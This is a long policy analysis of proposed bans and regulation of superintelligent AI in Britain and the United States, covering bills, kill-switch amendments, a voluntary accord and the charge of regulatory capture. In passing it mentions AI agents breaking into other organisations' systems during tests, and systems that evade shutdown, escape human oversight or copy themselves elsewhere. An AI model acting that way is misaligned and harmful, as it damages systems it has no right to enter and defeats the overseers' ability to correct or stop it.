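To address that problem, clause 32 of the bill would require the Home Secretary to seek an international agreement that bans superintelligence worldwide and restricts its precursors. The agreement should include inspections and enforcement, let other countries join later, and allow members to take measures to induce them to do so. The draft does not specify whether those measures would be rewards, sanctions or both.

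The government would have to convene or co-convene a meeting of ministers from different countries at least every six months. It would also have to report its progress to Parliament every year and publish its negotiating objectives in the first report. The bill names only the governments of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and leaves the choice of other countries to the Home Secretary. The Home Secretary could therefore leave out China, although a worldwide ban would have little effect without it.

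No law can compel other countries to agree, and a Home Secretary who tried and failed would still have complied with clause 32. A government that disliked the idea could hold the meetings and achieve nothing, though the annual reports would at least let MPs see this.

Another clause would require the government to have plans, within six months of the bill becoming law, in case someone in Britain or abroad develops a superintelligence anyway. The plans would cover the armed forces, the police and the continuity of government, and officials would have to rehearse them at least every six months.

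### Why the bill is unlikely to become law

A private member's bill is a bill introduced by an MP or peer who is not a government minister. Such bills can change the law like any other, but most fail, as Brown (2023) explained in *Private Members' Bill on Artificial Intelligence Introduced in House of Lords*, which covers a bill to regulate AI from Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* attributes the small number of these bills that become law to limits on parliamentary time, most of which the government controls.

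Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech proposing a new law. MPs debate most private members' bills on a few Fridays each session. Bills from members who win an annual ballot go first, and a Ten Minute Rule bill usually waits behind them. If the House runs out of time, a single MP can block the bill by calling out "object".

The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its general principles, for Friday 13 November. It is unclear from press reports whether MPs reached it that day. Mondaq had predicted that the bill would make little further progress without government support, but also called it arguably the most significant legislative move on AI safety in Britain so far. A bill can draw attention to an issue and put pressure on ministers without passing. Sobel writes in PoliticsHome that his bill will "compel the government to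 reckon with the threats on our doorstep".

### The letter to Burnham and the government's reply

More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 11 September, asking him to back the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue a treaty through "a coalition of the willing". The G20 is a more promising forum than the Five Eyes because both the United States and China belong to it. The signatories include 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, signed alongside the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith.

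The signatories come from several parties but are a small fraction of the 650 MPs and several hundred peers. Sobel also cites a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians who support ControlAI. They recognise superintelligence as a security threat and want binding regulation of the most powerful AI, which need not mean a ban. The coalition may be larger partly because it is easier to support regulation in general than a particular bill.

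The government told reporters that the bill was not the right approach, but *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. The government had taken a similar position in November 2025, when Baroness Lloyd, a government whip, said in a written answer that there was much uncertainty about superintelligent systems but that "the possibility of their development must be taken seriously" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). She added that existing rules already regulated AI.

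This frustrates some Labour supporters because the party promised legislation before it won the 2024 election. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that more than a year had passed without a bill. It called for the promised law to make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal and create a regulator to enforce the ban. A ban would have a far better chance of passing as a government bill than as a private member's bill. The next King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned legislation, is due in late 2027 at the earliest, according to Mondaq, but ministers can introduce bills before then.

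### Calls for regulation and a kill switch

Other parliamentarians have asked for action on superintelligence or advanced AI without asking for a ban. Members of the House of Lords proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill about protecting essential services. The amendments would let ministers order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system as a last resort, if it posed a catastrophic risk to critical infrastructure, national security or human life. They would not limit what companies could develop. Because the government bill is likely to pass, the amendments had a better chance of becoming law than Sobel's bill.

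Sobel also supports a kill switch. He backed a version that defines superintelligence as AI that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* suggests that if this version passed, its definition of superintelligence could be the first in any law. The definition in Sobel's own bill doesn't mention international stability, so a system might count as a superintelligence under one definition but not the other.

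The government rejected the Lords' proposal. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access would not prevent people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere. The second point is true of models that run on servers abroad, but it is a weak reason to refuse a power over servers in Britain, which would be useful even with that limit. A more serious objection is that officials might not notice the danger and act before a capable system had copied itself to other computers.

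Darren Jones, another Labour MP, wrote an open letter to Burnham and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. He urged the United Nations to intervene in what he called "the unsafe development of super intelligence", and argued governments must step in whether or not the companies' warnings are sincere. The word "unsafe" leaves room for safe superintelligence, so his letter is best read as a call for international control. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a new AI bill because of the scale and seriousness of the threat to human rights. This request for domestic regulation covers AI much more broadly than Sobel's bill does.

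Mondaq cites Anthropic's decision not to give the AI Security Institute its Mythos 5.1 model for testing before release as a further sign that voluntary arrangements are weakening. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but neither that law nor a British ban would give the institute control over what Anthropic builds in California.

### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it three weeks later. They presented it partly as a way to hold companies to their own promises. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders' office noted that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and claimed that none had taken meaningful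 steps to honour this. That is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some training after the July break-in, but the promises left each company to decide when its technology had passed that point.

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, narrowed their definition of superintelligence during September. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across "a broad range of domains or tasks", which today's models arguably do already. The definition in the release that accompanied the bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers systems that exceed human abilities across most domains. It also covers systems that could destroy or disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government.

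The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop, deploy, possess or fund a superintelligence, though a later Congress could repeal the law. The same prohibition would apply to any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", of which the bill lists six. They include the ability to evade shutdown commands, carry out unauthorised cyberattacks and improve the design of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*. Another is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it.

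Del Schlangen argues in *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (Reason, 2026) that this would outlaw the models companies use now. He cites the bill's sponsors, who wrote in September that AI can already hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Reason is a libertarian magazine and opposes the bill, but his reading is convincing on this point. The British draft punishes people for improving a dangerous skill, so a company could usually keep running a model it already had, whereas the American bill could make it illegal merely to possess that model. The sponsors may not intend this, because they also want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests companies could keep some models after modifying them.

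### The pause, and what would end it

The American bill would also pause advanced AI in general. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the head of the new department would adjust each year. The California and New York laws set a threshold ten times higher. The 25,000 chips that would need nearly four months for 10²⁶ operations could do 10²⁵ in about 12 days, so the pause would affect many developers that the state laws don't cover.

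During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one they had not yet released. People could keep using models already on the market, unless those models fell under the separate ban on precursors. Developers normally fix a safety flaw in a released model by retraining it, and the pause would seem to forbid this unless the bill makes an exception.

The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. There is no deadline. The president would appoint the department's head and Congress would have to fund it, so either could prolong the pause by doing nothing. A president who wanted to end it quickly could staff the department with people who would write lenient rules. Neither condition requires anyone to show that advanced AI has become safe.

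After the pause, companies would need the department's approval both to develop advanced models and to deploy them. The department could order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. This part of the bill resembles Altman's 2023 proposal for a licensing agency and is stricter than Amodei's current plan, which does not require a licence to train a model.

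Company decision-makers who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the prison terms for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Other employees could be banned from the industry for ten years. The government could also dissolve an offending company and seize its assets, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

The bill would also make it American policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. Unlike the British draft, the sponsors' summary of the bill does not specify how often officials should meet or what a treaty should contain. But an American ban would change the prospects for a treaty much more than a British one, because the United States has more influence over other countries' AI: its companies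 design most of the advanced chips used to train it.

### Its prospects in Congress

Both versions of the bill, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, went to committee in September, and neither has become law. They will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Some employees of AI companies endorsed it in a personal capacity, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, but no leading developer has backed it.

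Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original House sponsors, wants the pause and the ban at the top of the agenda on the first day. Passing the ban would still be difficult. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, notes that a bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so the ban would need four Republican senators even if every Democrat voted for it. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House, so an override would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans.

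President Trump would almost certainly veto the Sanders-Casar bill. He told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He seemed to mean AI in general, which he has told his administration to call "super intelligence". The remark is therefore poor evidence of his views on AI that far exceeds human ability, but he also said in the speech that he would not rein the technology in.

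Casar has since suggested a narrower ban. On 6 November, the day after METR published its study of Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. He then said on a podcast that a "skinny bill" on this alone would be an important priority and might attract Republicans. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill, but Schlangen notes that the term appears only once in that bill and is not defined. Casar would need a definition that distinguishes a program that helps researchers from one that replaces them. He could start with the British draft's requirement for human approval at each stage.

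In March, Sanders introduced a separate AI bill, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws that protect the public from AI. It would slow the growth of computing power but would not ban superintelligence. Data centres may also be a better subject for a bipartisan coalition, since Steve Bannon opposes them too (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

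| Measure | Definition of superintelligence | What it prohibits | International duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (ControlAI's May draft) | AI that can seriously damage national security by overpowering, evading or subverting the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | Developing, deploying or operating it; work designed to improve precursor skills; AI research without human approval at each stage | Home Secretary must seek a worldwide ban, convene ministers twice a year and report annually | Introduced 8 September 2026; second reading scheduled for 13 November; government does not support it |
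| UK kill-switch amendments | In the version Sobel backed, AI that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability | Nothing in advance; ministers could order a shutdown in an emergency | None; the power is domestic | Government rejected the Lords' proposal |
| US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Developing, deploying, possessing or funding it, or any system with a precursor trait; temporary pause on training above 10²⁵ operations | US policy to prevent it worldwide through agreements, allied coordination and export controls | In committee since September 2026; expires in January unless reintroduced |

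## The case against new limits, and the charge of regulatory capture

Many people who oppose a ban on superintelligence also oppose the milder rules that the companies want. They say such rules would shield today's leading developers from competitors, help China or distract governments from harm that AI already does. The Trump administration prefers voluntary commitments, and on 29 September it persuaded six companies to sign some.

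### The opponents' case

David Sacks objects to Amodei's plan because of the cost of compliance. In a post that VandeHei and Allen quote, he called its requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs that sell a single family of models. He said the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

A fixed compliance cost is hardest on small companies because it does not grow with sales. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on it, while one with $50 million spends 40%. The large company might even gain from the rules if they drove smaller competitors out of the market.

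Amodei's plan applies to frontier models, which few startups can afford to train, so most small models would be exempt. Sacks has a better point about small companies that adapt a large model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes both the original training run and any later fine-tuning in a model's computing total. A business that fine-tuned an open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations might therefore count as a frontier developer, despite having done a tiny fraction of the training. Congress could easily exempt such businesses, but as VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates worry that users can customise downloadable models until few safeguards remain. An exemption would not address that risk.

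Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, suspects AI companies of "asking for barriers to entry". "That sure sounds like moat digging," he added, according to NDTV Profit. He was talking about an exemption from competition law that would let the companies coordinate on safety, but his suspicion applies to regulation too. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep new competitors out.

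Defenders of open models have made this charge for years. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. He feared that rules against open AI research would leave a few companies in control of the technology. Open models let universities and small companies study and adapt AI without a developer's permission. Their developers cannot comply with some possible rules, such as an order to recall a model. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open models, and recommended monitoring them. Models have become far more capable since then. Developers can test both open and closed models before release, and testing matters more for open models because they cannot be recalled.

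President Trump has called talk of AI's risk to humanity a "hoax" designed to help China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. A national law could slow American developers without binding many Chinese ones. That objection applies to any limit that binds only one side, but it is weaker against incident reports and audits, which cost money but need not delay a model.

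Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks market forces are enough to make companies innovate safely. He says companies will pace themselves until they are confident that customers will appreciate the product. Customers can punish a company for a bad product, but no customer had bought the agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test. Huang's company also sells the chips that developers use to train their models, so a slowdown could reduce its sales.

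Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks talk of extinction draws attention away from present dangers. She points out that militaries already use AI systems to kill people. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times also names surveillance and the environmental effects of data centres as neglected subjects.

The FRONTIER Act partly supports Shoker's argument. Its definition of a catastrophic risk is much like California's and covers only single incidents, which leaves out harm that builds up gradually, such as mass surveillance. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so most of the military uses that worry her would fall outside it. Congress could address those in other bills, but it has limited time for AI, and the companies are asking it to spend that time on catastrophes.

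### The White House accord

The voluntary alternative is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories as Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai of Google. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign.

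Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control that the signatories promised. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks whether these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

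The accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and agree on the tests with that auditor. None of the four layers requires a company to publish the results, report incidents to the government or hold back a model that fails. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

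Voluntary commitments could still have some legal effect. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that they can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. Someone suing a developer for negligence could argue that a careful company would have hired an outside auditor, since the developer's competitors had promised to.

Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" in October. It will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December and set the first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed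 to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to hold their board committees' first meetings by then.

After two months, the accord has produced a timetable but no published audit. The accord may change more at the other four companies, since Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to outside evaluators before they signed. The voluntary route is faster, though. The companies signed only 17 days after Amodei's September essay, by which time the FRONTIER Act had spent two months in committee.

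### What capture and sincere concern would each predict

The developers' public statements cannot show whether they want safety or protection from competitors, because either motive would lead them to ask for regulation. Their behaviour is more informative in cases where the two motives would lead them to act differently.

| Evidence | If companies mainly want an advantage | If they mainly fear what they are building |
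|---|---|---|
| Rules they support | Rules that they already meet, or that cost smaller rivals more | Rules that bind the most capable models, including their own |
| Power to block models | Oppose it, or leave it weak | Accept it, though their own models would probably face it first |
| State laws | Replace them with a weaker federal law | Keep stricter state laws, or replace them only with something as strong |
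| Timing | More warnings before share offerings and elections | More warnings after new evidence of danger |
| Own conduct | Restraint that costs little | Costly restraint before any law requires it |

The motives can also coexist. The economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983 how American Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists disapproved of drinking, while the bootleggers wanted the legal shops closed. A chief executive could sincerely fear AI and also notice that a particular rule would hurt a competitor.

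Regulatory capture can also produce weak rules. Sacks and Ferguson accuse incumbents of wanting rules heavy enough to keep newcomers out, while some safety advocates fear that incumbents want rules light enough to change nothing at their own companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wants a much slower path to superintelligence, told the Associated Press that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to act.

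### The companies' lobbying record

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, undergo outside audits and be able to shut their models down. The attorney general could have sued developers that caused serious harm. Few startups could have afforded a $100 million training run, so the bill offered the leading companies little protection from small competitors.

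OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047. In a letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, its chief strategy officer Jason Kwon argued that Congress, rather than individual states, should regulate frontier AI. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Musk supported it. Anthropic first asked for amendments, including weaker powers to punish developers before any harm had occurred. After Wiener made some of these changes, Amodei told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

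This episode counts against OpenAI's sincerity more than Anthropic's, but it is poor evidence that either wanted to keep newcomers out. OpenAI opposed a bill aimed at large developers only 15 months after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. A company can reasonably prefer one national law to several state laws, but Congress was not close to passing a comparable bill, so in practice OpenAI's position meant leaving frontier models unregulated. Anthropic supported the principle but sought a weaker bill.

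The companies differed again in 2025 over SB 53, the narrower law that California eventually passed. Anthropic endorsed it before Newsom signed it. OpenAI asked him to treat developers as compliant with the state's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or made a testing agreement with the federal government. That would have avoided duplicated work but also reduced what California could require of them.

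OpenAI's endorsement of four California bills in September 2026 was therefore a real change, especially since the company had lobbied against some of them. It came after the break-in at Hugging Face, which gave OpenAI new evidence of danger and badly damaged its reputation. Both explanations predict a change at that point. Lehane's remark about Congress a few days later, "Whatever we can get through," suggests that OpenAI wanted a law quickly and was flexible about its contents. A company might also hurry if it expected strict rules eventually and wanted milder ones passed first.

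The companies have welcomed voluntary measures as readily as binding ones. When Trump signed his June order on voluntary model reviews, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called it an important step, according to Fortune (2026). Conrad Stosz, who previously led CAISI, the federal office that evaluates AI models, says the companies choose their own evaluators instead of asking for more oversight from that office. That criticism is fair for the September commitments, but OpenAI's June blueprint did ask Congress to strengthen CAISI and require it to test the most capable models. Stosz now works for Transluce, which evaluates models and could gain or lose work depending on who does the testing.

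Amodei's request for a federal power to block models is harder to explain as self-interest. Anthropic has some of the most capable models, so it would be among the first companies to have one blocked. But it already does much of what it wants Congress to require, so a law would cost it less in new staff and procedures than it would cost a competitor that had not prepared. Officials might also copy Anthropic's methods when writing the rules.

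### Money, share offerings and pauses

People connected to the two companies have funded opposite sides in politics. Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were early donors to Leading the Future, a political group that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. The group wants a single national framework instead of a patchwork of state AI rules. An early target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

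Brockman's donation was personal, so it does not show what OpenAI wanted. But it is in some tension with the statement he and Altman wrote in November calling for limits on superintelligence. Anthropic's donation is consistent with sincere concern, and it also bought the company political influence. If the leading developers had worked together to capture Congress, they would probably not have paid for opposing campaigns.

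Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thinks the calls for caution are partly a pitch to investors before share offerings. "It's genius and they're all going to make a lot of money," he told the Associated Press. A company that looks like the safest choice may attract capital and deals for computing power, which smaller competitors then struggle to get.

The timing of the warnings is weak evidence for or against Rolfes's account. Anthropic listed its shares in November, two months after Amodei's essay on pacing, which fits the account. But the essay also followed the July break-ins, and Altman and Amodei had both asked for regulation years earlier. Warnings can also hurt a share offering, because investors may worry about lawsuits, delays or a government order to withdraw a product. OpenAI slowed its plans for a 2026 listing as Altman raised the alarm, according to an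 NDTV Profit headline.

OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's postponed pretraining run could be better evidence, because both companies gave up something of value. Outsiders can't calculate how much. Chips that aren't training a new model can still serve paying customers or run safety research, so the companies lost less than the full value of the training time. The lost lead may matter more, but only if competitors kept developing their models.

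OpenAI's pause also followed incidents in which its agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Continuing without better security could have led to more break-ins, lawsuits and an official order to stop, so even a company that cared only about profit might have paused. Anthropic says no such incidents caused its own delay. If that is true, the delay is stronger evidence of concern than OpenAI's pause.

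Anthropic's record fits sincere concern mixed with commercial advantage. OpenAI's record until this summer looks more like an attempt to avoid strict rules, and its change of position is too recent to show whether it will last. There is less evidence for the charge that either company wants to crush startups. The bills should still be judged on their merits, because even a selfish company can propose a good rule.

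### Who would pay under the federal bills

Before the FRONTIER Act, its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a broader draft, the 269-page Great American AI Act, on 4 June. It would have required developers with revenue over $500 million to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and pay for outside audits. CAISI would have licensed the auditors, who would have checked whether a company's plan was good enough and whether the company followed it (DLA Piper, 2026).

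For three years, the draft would also have overridden state laws aimed at AI model development. It would have left in place state laws on how people use AI and laws that apply to businesses generally, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission still rejected the draft within hours. The draft would have displaced a California law that makes developers publish training data summaries, a requirement that has little to do with catastrophic risk. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a second attempt at preemption, in a defence bill, also failed.

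The sponsors then split up the draft. Eleven bills that together contained most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's duties grow with its size. Any company that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model must publish a report when it deploys the model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. If it has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years, it must publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department.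 The verifier judges whether the company's precautions are adequate and reports at least every six months.

Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the bill covers only a "handful of companies" and spares startups. The thresholds largely support his claim. The smallest company that needs an annual audit spends about $333 million a year on AI, so a compliance cost of $20 million would be about 6% of that. For the smallest company that needs a licensed verifier, the same cost would be about 0.6%, although its actual costs would be higher because there would be more to check. Sacks is right that fixed costs take a larger share of the smaller company's spending, but even that company is not a small firm.

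The revenue test also leaves a gap for developers that spend heavily but earn little. Safe Superintelligence Inc., Sutskever's company, began in 2024 with a plan to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. A developer like that could spend billions and train very capable models, yet avoid both the audit and the verifier. Congress could close this gap by basing the test on spending alone.

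The bill could still help incumbents if there were too few licensed verifiers. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, warns that a growing developer might run out of money while waiting for a verifier. The largest companies would need verifiers first and could hire the best ones before anyone else reached the threshold. The sponsors anticipated some of this, and their bill would require an annual government report on barriers to entry for verifiers and on their independence from the AI industry.

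Safety advocates have their own reasons to think the companies would face weak regulation. A verifier would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so it could accept a real chance of hundreds of deaths if it expected the model to save thousands of lives through medical research. People harmed by a model could sue its verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. The Commerce Department could raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them, even if training a dangerous model became much cheaper.

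The bill's penalties are heavier than those in the state laws it would displace. A developer could pay up to $1 million for each day of a violation, or $365 million over a year, whereas New York's maximum is $3 million for a repeat violation. State attorneys general could also sue for penalties. But if the federal attorney general sued first over a breach of the verification rules, no state could sue that company for the same violation until the federal case ended. An administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore sue first to delay the states.

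The bill does let the commerce secretary restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the secretary renewed it on fresh findings. The company could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on these grounds in any other way.

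That last rule protects companies from the kind of improvised intervention that froze Anthropic's models in June. It also partly addresses the worry that officials would abuse their power, because they would have to give written reasons and tell Congress. A company normally could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final order replaced it, so it might lose several weeks even if the order was a mistake.

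The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower than the June draft's, but it has no three-year expiry date. It would not override California's law on training data unless a disclosure related to catastrophic risk. The advocacy group ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the preemption and objects that whistleblowers would have no channel for reporting violations. The June draft had included protection for whistleblowers against retaliation.

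| Measure | Who is covered | Audit duties | Preemption | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Frontier developers; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Licensed auditors check compliance and the adequacy of the safety plan | State laws on AI model development, for three years | Split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Annual audit for large developers; licensed verifier for the largest | State rules on frontier risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no expiry date | In House committees since July; Trahan is rewriting it |
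| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar proposal | — | — | — | Senate proposal on catastrophic risks, still taking shape in September |
| Banks and Schiff bill | AI companies that share specified safety information | None | — | Folded into the annual defence bill by mid-September, according to a person familiar with it |

### Can competitors agree to slow down?

A federal law would give the companies shared rules, but Amodei also wants them to coordinate before any law passes. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions do not automatically excuse them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the claim that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers who agreed to delay their models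 on the grounds that competition made them careless would be making a similar argument.

Lehane said in September that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and did not need an antitrust exemption. He compared the work to airlines helping one another with safety. The comparison fits sharing information about a security flaw or a model's misbehaviour, but it fits a joint limit on capability less well, because airlines do not agree to postpone better aircraft.

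The bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would protect only the exchange of information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Companies could warn one another under this exemption, but they would need another legal basis for an agreement to slow down.

Ferguson's worry about barriers to entry does not quite fit a private slowdown either. If three leading developers held back voluntarily, they would save money on training and customers might suffer from slower progress, but companies outside the agreement would have more time to catch up. A slowdown would protect the leaders only if it also bound their competitors, which is what Amodei wants a law to do. Congress would then need to make sure that the safety standards did not simply preserve the leaders' position.

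### What the midterms changed

In September, Obernolte hoped for a November committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote on a combined package. The Democrats' victory gave Trahan a reason to wait for a more favourable Congress. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes by the end of November. Her new version would let stricter state laws survive, expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement.

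Democratic control does not guarantee a quick vote. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because they want to keep their authority over the subject. A new cross-party AI safety caucus has more than two dozen members, but it cannot advance a bill by itself. Any law would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that Amodei's latest proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

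How the companies respond to Trahan's rewrite will also be evidence of their motives. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act when the bill would have displaced state rules on frontier safety. If OpenAI lobbies just as hard for a version that keeps stricter state laws and adds audits of its most valuable research, it will be harder to argue that the company mainly wanted to preempt state laws. Anthropic has not said which state laws it would still want Congress to override.

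## Whether superintelligence can be defined and measured

A limit on AI must specify which systems it covers, and officials must be able to check whether a system is covered before it does harm. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so a test for one can't be tried on a real example. Lawmakers and developers have suggested four criteria: the damage a system could do, the computing power used to build it, its test results, and its perplexity, a score for how well it predicts text.

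| Basis of the rule | What it measures | When | Who applies it | What it could miss | What it could wrongly catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Whether a system could seriously damage national security | With certainty only after the damage; before that, by judgement | Ministers, prosecutors and courts | A dangerous system that has not yet shown what it can do | A narrow but destructive program |
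| Training compute | Number of operations | Before training starts | The developer | Efficiently trained models; gains from tools | Inefficient or specialised models |
| Tested capability | Performance on chosen tasks | Late in training and afterwards | The developer, a government institute or an outside evaluator | Abilities that testers fail to draw out | Models that do well only on the test |
| Perplexity | Prediction of text the model has not seen | Throughout pretraining | The developer, on a shared set of text | Gains from later training and tools | Models that predict text well but can do little harm |

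### The damage a system could do

Alex Sobel's bill in Britain defines superintelligence by its power to damage national security. This definition describes what people fear, and it won't go out of date when the technology changes. But nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat the army. Officials would have to predict this from smaller experiments, and a court might disagree with their prediction.

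Whether a system legally counts as a superintelligence also depends on the defenses against it. If the police and the armed forces fixed the weaknesses in their networks, a system could stop meeting the legal definition without changing.

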